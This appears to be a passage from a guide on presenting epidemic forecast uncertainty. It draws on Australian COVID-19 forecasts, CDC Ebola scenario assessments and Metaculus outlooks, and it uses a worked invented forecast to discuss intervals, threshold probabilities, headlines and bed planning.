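Australian COVID-19 forecasts show what a second interval can add. In 2020, state and territory governments received weekly forecasts of daily cases for the next four weeks. *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response* (Moss, Price and colleagues, 2023) evaluated one of the models that produced them.

Victoria's second wave that winter peaked at about 450 locally acquired cases a day. During its onset, the lower bound of the 95% interval usually fell to zero within about two weeks of the forecast date, while the upper bound rose above 1,000 cases a day. In the forecast of 22 July, the upper bound reached 45,000 a day, about a hundred times the actual peak. Someone who saw only these intervals would have learned little except that the wave might die out or grow very large.

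The 50% intervals were much narrower and changed in informative ways:

| Forecast date | How the intervals compared with later cases |
|---|---|
| 24 June | 50% interval flat; only the 95% interval included a large outbreak |
| 1 July | 50% interval included rising cases, and its upper bound was close to the later counts |
| 8 July | Even the 95% interval was too low |
| 15 July | 50% interval contained all later counts |
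| 22 and 29 July | 50% interval too low after the peak |
| 5 August | 50% interval contained all later counts |

On 24 June, a large outbreak lay in the tail of the distribution, but by 1 July it was within the 50% interval. The 95% interval was useful too, because it gave the only warning on 24 June. The failure on 8 July happened mainly because reporting delays had suddenly lengthened, so cases seemed to be falling when they were not. The format had little to do with it.

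Some of the width was avoidable. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the Australian forecasts, found that before the peak this model had projected sustained exponential growth. An ensemble of three models projected less growth and scored better before the peak, but worse after it. Neither paper tested whether having two intervals helped officials make better decisions.

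A 50% interval should always come with a 95% interval or a threshold probability, because on its own it hides the risk in the tail. In the invented forecast, a quarter of the probability lies above the 50% interval, and that quarter accounts for 69% of the mean. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2026) reports both a 50% interval and a threshold probability for US cases of clade I mpox by the end of 2026. It gives a central estimate of 37, a 50% interval from 28 to 47, and a 3.4% chance of more than 100. A lognormal distribution with that median and 50% interval would give only about a 0.5% chance of more than 100, so readers could not have inferred the 3.4% from the interval.

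### Threshold probabilities

Officials often need to know whether cases will pass a certain number. For *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 people from 46 countries about COVID-19 forecasts and interviewed 13. Interviewees found forecasts most useful for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to order more tests, and often found point estimates and statistical intervals hard to apply.

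Victoria faced such a decision in September 2020. Its government planned to ease restrictions once the 14-day average of daily cases fell to certain levels, the first of which was 50. On 19 August, the 50% interval for 13 September ran from 7 to 94 cases a day, which included the threshold. The probability of reaching the threshold by then was 47%, and a week later it was 64%. The average reached 50 on 13 September.

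The forecasters calculated these probabilities by counting the simulated trajectories that met the condition. For the four thresholds, the forecasts gave a probability above 50% two to four weeks ahead. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the probabilities were calibrated, because the comparison covers only thresholds that Victoria reached, on the dates when it reached them.

A forecaster could choose a threshold to alarm or reassure people. The invented forecast supports both "a 72% chance of more than 500 cases" and "a 91% chance of fewer than 5,000". ECDC warns more generally that how a question is framed can influence modelling results and their interpretation. The best protection is to base the threshold on the decision to be made, and to set it before anyone runs the model, as Victoria's plan did. If no decision requires a particular threshold, the forecaster can report probabilities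 for several thresholds across the range.

Even several thresholds leave out how bad the worst outcomes are, so a median and a 95% interval should accompany them.

### Scenarios and verbal categories

Separate scenarios suit decisions about control measures because they show how the outcome depends on what people do. Interviewees in Sweden, Zimbabwe, Laos and the UK told Christen and colleagues they had used scenarios to compare options such as lockdowns and school closures. Scenarios come without probabilities, so readers also need to know which one is closest to the current situation, as with CDC's 2026 Ebola projections.

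A verbal category goes further and leaves out most of the numbers. CDC's *Scenario assessment* (2025) is a careful example. It covers an outbreak of Ebola in Kasai Province, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and defines three scenarios for the following three months:

- Scenario A: fewer than 100 cases in total, with no transmission after three months
- Scenario B: 100 to 500 cases, with the outbreak probably declining
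- Scenario C: more than 500 cases and exponential growth

CDC's experts chose the most likely scenario using their own judgement and six indicators of factors such as case growth, vaccination and geographic spread.

| Assessment date | Latest case count | Most likely scenario | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 57 | B | Low |
| 10 October 2025 | 64 | A | Moderate |
| 24 October 2025 | 64 | A | Moderate |

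No new cases appeared after 26 September, and the health ministry declared the outbreak over on 1 December. Scenario A was therefore correct, and CDC had moved to it within two weeks of its first assessment.

The assessment has several features worth copying. It compares each scenario with past outbreaks. For scenario B, these include a 2007 outbreak of 264 cases in the same region. It also lists what could change the assessment, which CDC committed to reviewing every two weeks.

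But it gives no probabilities. "Most likely" could mean 40% or 95%, so readers can't tell how worried to be about scenario C, and nobody can score the first assessment. The confidence level doesn't supply a probability either. It depends on the quality and amount of evidence and on how well different lines of evidence agree, according to *How CFA Conducts Risk Assessments*, a page from CDC's forecasting center. For example, someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

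The categories also have to fit the outbreak. The invented forecast gives scenario A a probability of 2.5%, B 25% and C 72%, so its label would be "scenario C", a category that includes both 600 cases and 10,000.

*Towards more transparent risk assessment of communicable diseases* recommends that experts express the probability of introduction and the magnitude of spread as numbers, rather than summarize a risk with a single word such as "low" or "high". CDC could have followed this advice by adding a rough probability to each of its three scenarios.

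Words are still useful, including early in an outbreak, when information is limited. CDC designed its scenario assessments for this period, according to *CFA's Outbreak Response Work*. Some readers may also prefer words. One person interviewed by Christen and colleagues found "high certainty" and "low certainty" more intuitive than statistics. In their survey, 18 of 25 respondents in high-income countries said that presenting uncertainty explicitly gave them confidence in a forecast, compared with 3 of 13 in low-income countries. Both groups are small and probably overrepresent people with connections to modellers. The safest choice is to use words together with numbers and to give officials a chance to question the forecasters, which respondents at all income levels valued.

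### A full report of the invented forecast

Suppose it is 1 March, health workers have reported 100 cases, and the forecast is lognormal. A full report could read:

> This forecast covers the total number of reported cases by 30 May, including the 100 reported by 1 March. The median is 1,000 cases, with a 50% probability that the total will be between 450 and 2,200 and a 95% probability that it will be between 100 and 10,000. The probability of at least 2,000 cases is 28%, of at least 5,000 is 9%, and of at least 10,000 is 2.5%. The median is low in the range because growth multiplies. Slower growth than expected can lower the total by at most 900 cases, while faster growth can raise it by thousands. A total near 10,000 would require cases to keep doubling every two weeks until the end of May, with little effect from control measures or changes in behavior and no change in the share of cases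 that health workers find. The growth rate is the main source of uncertainty, and more weeks of case counts, sorted by the date when patients fell ill, would narrow the forecast most. The next update is on 8 March.

The paragraph on the upper tail matters because the upper bound depends heavily on sustained growth. If the growth rate in the fastest outbreaks halved after 45 days, the upper bound would be about 3,200 instead of 10,000. The range of growth rates must allow for how governments and the public may respond. If it doesn't, the result is a scenario projection and should be labelled as one.

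The forecaster can also say how much the forecast would improve with better data. Halving the error in the growth rate would narrow the 95% interval to about 320 to 3,200. If weekly counts scatter randomly around steady exponential growth, halving the error takes about 60% more weeks of data.

The forecaster can treat the impossible totals below 100 as outbreaks with no further cases, and none of the numbers in the report change.

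#### A headline

A headline has room for one or two numbers:

> Even chance that outbreak will pass 1,000 cases by 30 May, with 9% chance of 5,000 or more

"Most likely 1,000 cases" would be wrong, because 1,000 is the median and not the mode. Readers could mistake the figure in "1,000 cases expected" for the mean. "Up to 10,000 cases" gives the upper bound without its probability and wrongly suggests that the total can't be higher.

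An official in Iceland told Christen and colleagues that decision-makers often want to know if things will be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". If last year's outbreak had 1,000 cases, the forecast implies a 28% chance that this one will be at least twice as large, a 28% chance that it will be at most half as large, and a 44% chance that it will be somewhere in between.

#### A version for the planner

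The health ministry's version should be about beds, at one for every ten cases:

| Beds available | Probability that patients need more |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 28% |
| 450 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

At the cost ratio used earlier, the best order is 450.

The planner also needs to know when to reconsider. In the invented model each outbreak grows at a constant rate, so the number of cases after 30 days indicates how large the outbreak will become. An outbreak that will need 450 beds on 30 May has about 360 cases on 31 March. The report can therefore give the ministry two months' warning by adding, "If there are more than 360 cases by 31 March, 450 beds will probably not be enough."

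Seeing how past forecasts performed helps planners decide how far to trust the current one. In its weekly reports, the Australian team plotted earlier forecasts against the latest data. Moss and colleagues call this a simple way to show recent performance in their 2026 review.

#### A technical appendix

The appendix is for people who want to check the forecast, score it or use it in another model. It should contain:

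- the definition of a reported case, the date of the last data and the model version
- the distribution (lognormal, with a median of 1,000 and σ of 1.17) and more quantiles, such as 220 for 10% and 4,500 for 90%
- the assumed growth rates, with a median of 2.56% a day and a 95% interval from zero to 5.12%
- the number of simulations and the share in which the outbreak ended early
- the simulated trajectories and the code
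- the coverage and WIS of earlier forecasts, on both the ordinary and the log scale

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* gives a fuller checklist, EPIFORGE, developed with an international panel of modellers and model users.

### Rules for numbers and graphs

Forecasters should not use plus-or-minus notation for a skewed forecast, because the two bounds are at different distances from the median. "1,000, within a factor of 10" is correct for the invented forecast, but stating the two bounds is clearer.

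Forecasters should round their numbers to match the precision of their method. With 500 simulations, chance alone gives the upper bound of the invented forecast a standard error of about 14% and the median one of about 7%. "450 to 2,200" is therefore better than "453 to 2,209", which suggests more precision than the method can provide. Metaculus gives a central estimate of 3,498 US measles cases in 2026, with a 50% interval from 2,850 to 4,445, and could round that estimate to 3,500 without losing useful information.

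A graph of the invented forecast needs a log axis, because on a linear axis 10 centimeters high, the lower half of the distribution would occupy the bottom centimeter. Many people misread log axes, so the axis should have labels at 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 and a note that each step is roughly a tripling, and the graph should have a plain table beside it. If the graph shows cases over time, it should also show a few simulated trajectories over the shaded bands. The Australian team found this surprisingly useful for keeping readers from mistaking the edge of a band for the path of an epidemic. The team also plotted the timing and size of the peak separately.

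The table should come straight from the model's output to avoid copying errors. For example, the summary of the Metaculus report gives a central estimate of 27 mpox cases, which is outside the stated interval of 28 to 47, while the main text gives 37.

Forecasters should report new cases separately from those that have already occurred. The annual forecast of US measles cases includes 1,842 that had occurred by 7 May. Subtracting them leaves about 1,660 new cases, with a 50% interval from 1,010 to 2,600. The upper end of this interval is 2.6 times the lower end, compared with only 1.6 times for the annual total.

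The report should also separate the chance of extinction from the size of outbreaks that take off. The same applies to places without any cases. For Australian states that had eliminated the virus, the model examined by Moss and colleagues in 2023 kept the chance of reintroduction separate from its consequences, and predicted zero cases unless there was evidence that the virus had returned. A reader who saw only the zeros would have been too confident, so the probability of reintroduction has to appear next to them.

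Forecasters who pool scenarios should always state the weights. Pooling all of CDC's 2026 Ebola runs with 50 assumed deaths would give a 21% chance of at least 20,000 cases. This treats the four isolation levels as equally likely, which Mooring and colleagues never claimed. With weights of 70%, 20%, 10% and zero, from the least isolation to the most, the chance would be 49%.

### When an interval is too wide

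A forecast can be useful even when its interval is very wide. The invented interval spans two orders of magnitude, but the ministry can still calculate that it should order 450 beds. Other decisions don't depend on the number of cases. Contact tracing, for example, is worthwhile whether the outbreak is heading for 100 cases or 10,000.

A forecast is too wide to guide a decision when the best choice depends on parts of the distribution that the forecaster can't defend. Suppose two models seem equally credible and both have a median of 1,000 cases, but F is 10 in the first and 100 in the second. At the same cost ratio, the best order is 450 beds under the first model and about 2,030 under the second. Averaging them would only hide the uncertainty about which model is right.

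The first remedy is to forecast over a shorter horizon. For 31 March, both models have a median of 215 cases, and the best order is 36 beds under one and 59 under the other. If the ministry can add beds within a month, it can order about 60 now and decide on the rest when it has more data. If beds take three months to arrive, it has to decide now, and the forecaster should show it both results.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, English modellers normally published projections for four or six weeks but chose shorter periods when uncertainty was high, such as when the Omicron variant emerged, according to *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*.

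Sometimes even a short-term forecast is unreliable. SPI-M-O warned that when cases are few or transmission varies greatly across a region, estimates of R and the growth rate become "insufficiently robust to inform policy decisions". Forecasters can instead report an estimate of current infections, scenarios for the main control options, and a verbal assessment that states its confidence level and what evidence would change it. They should also explain why there is no longer-term forecast and when they will try again. If they can't rule out a very large outbreak, they should say so, because readers may otherwise assume from the missing forecast that there is little to worry about.
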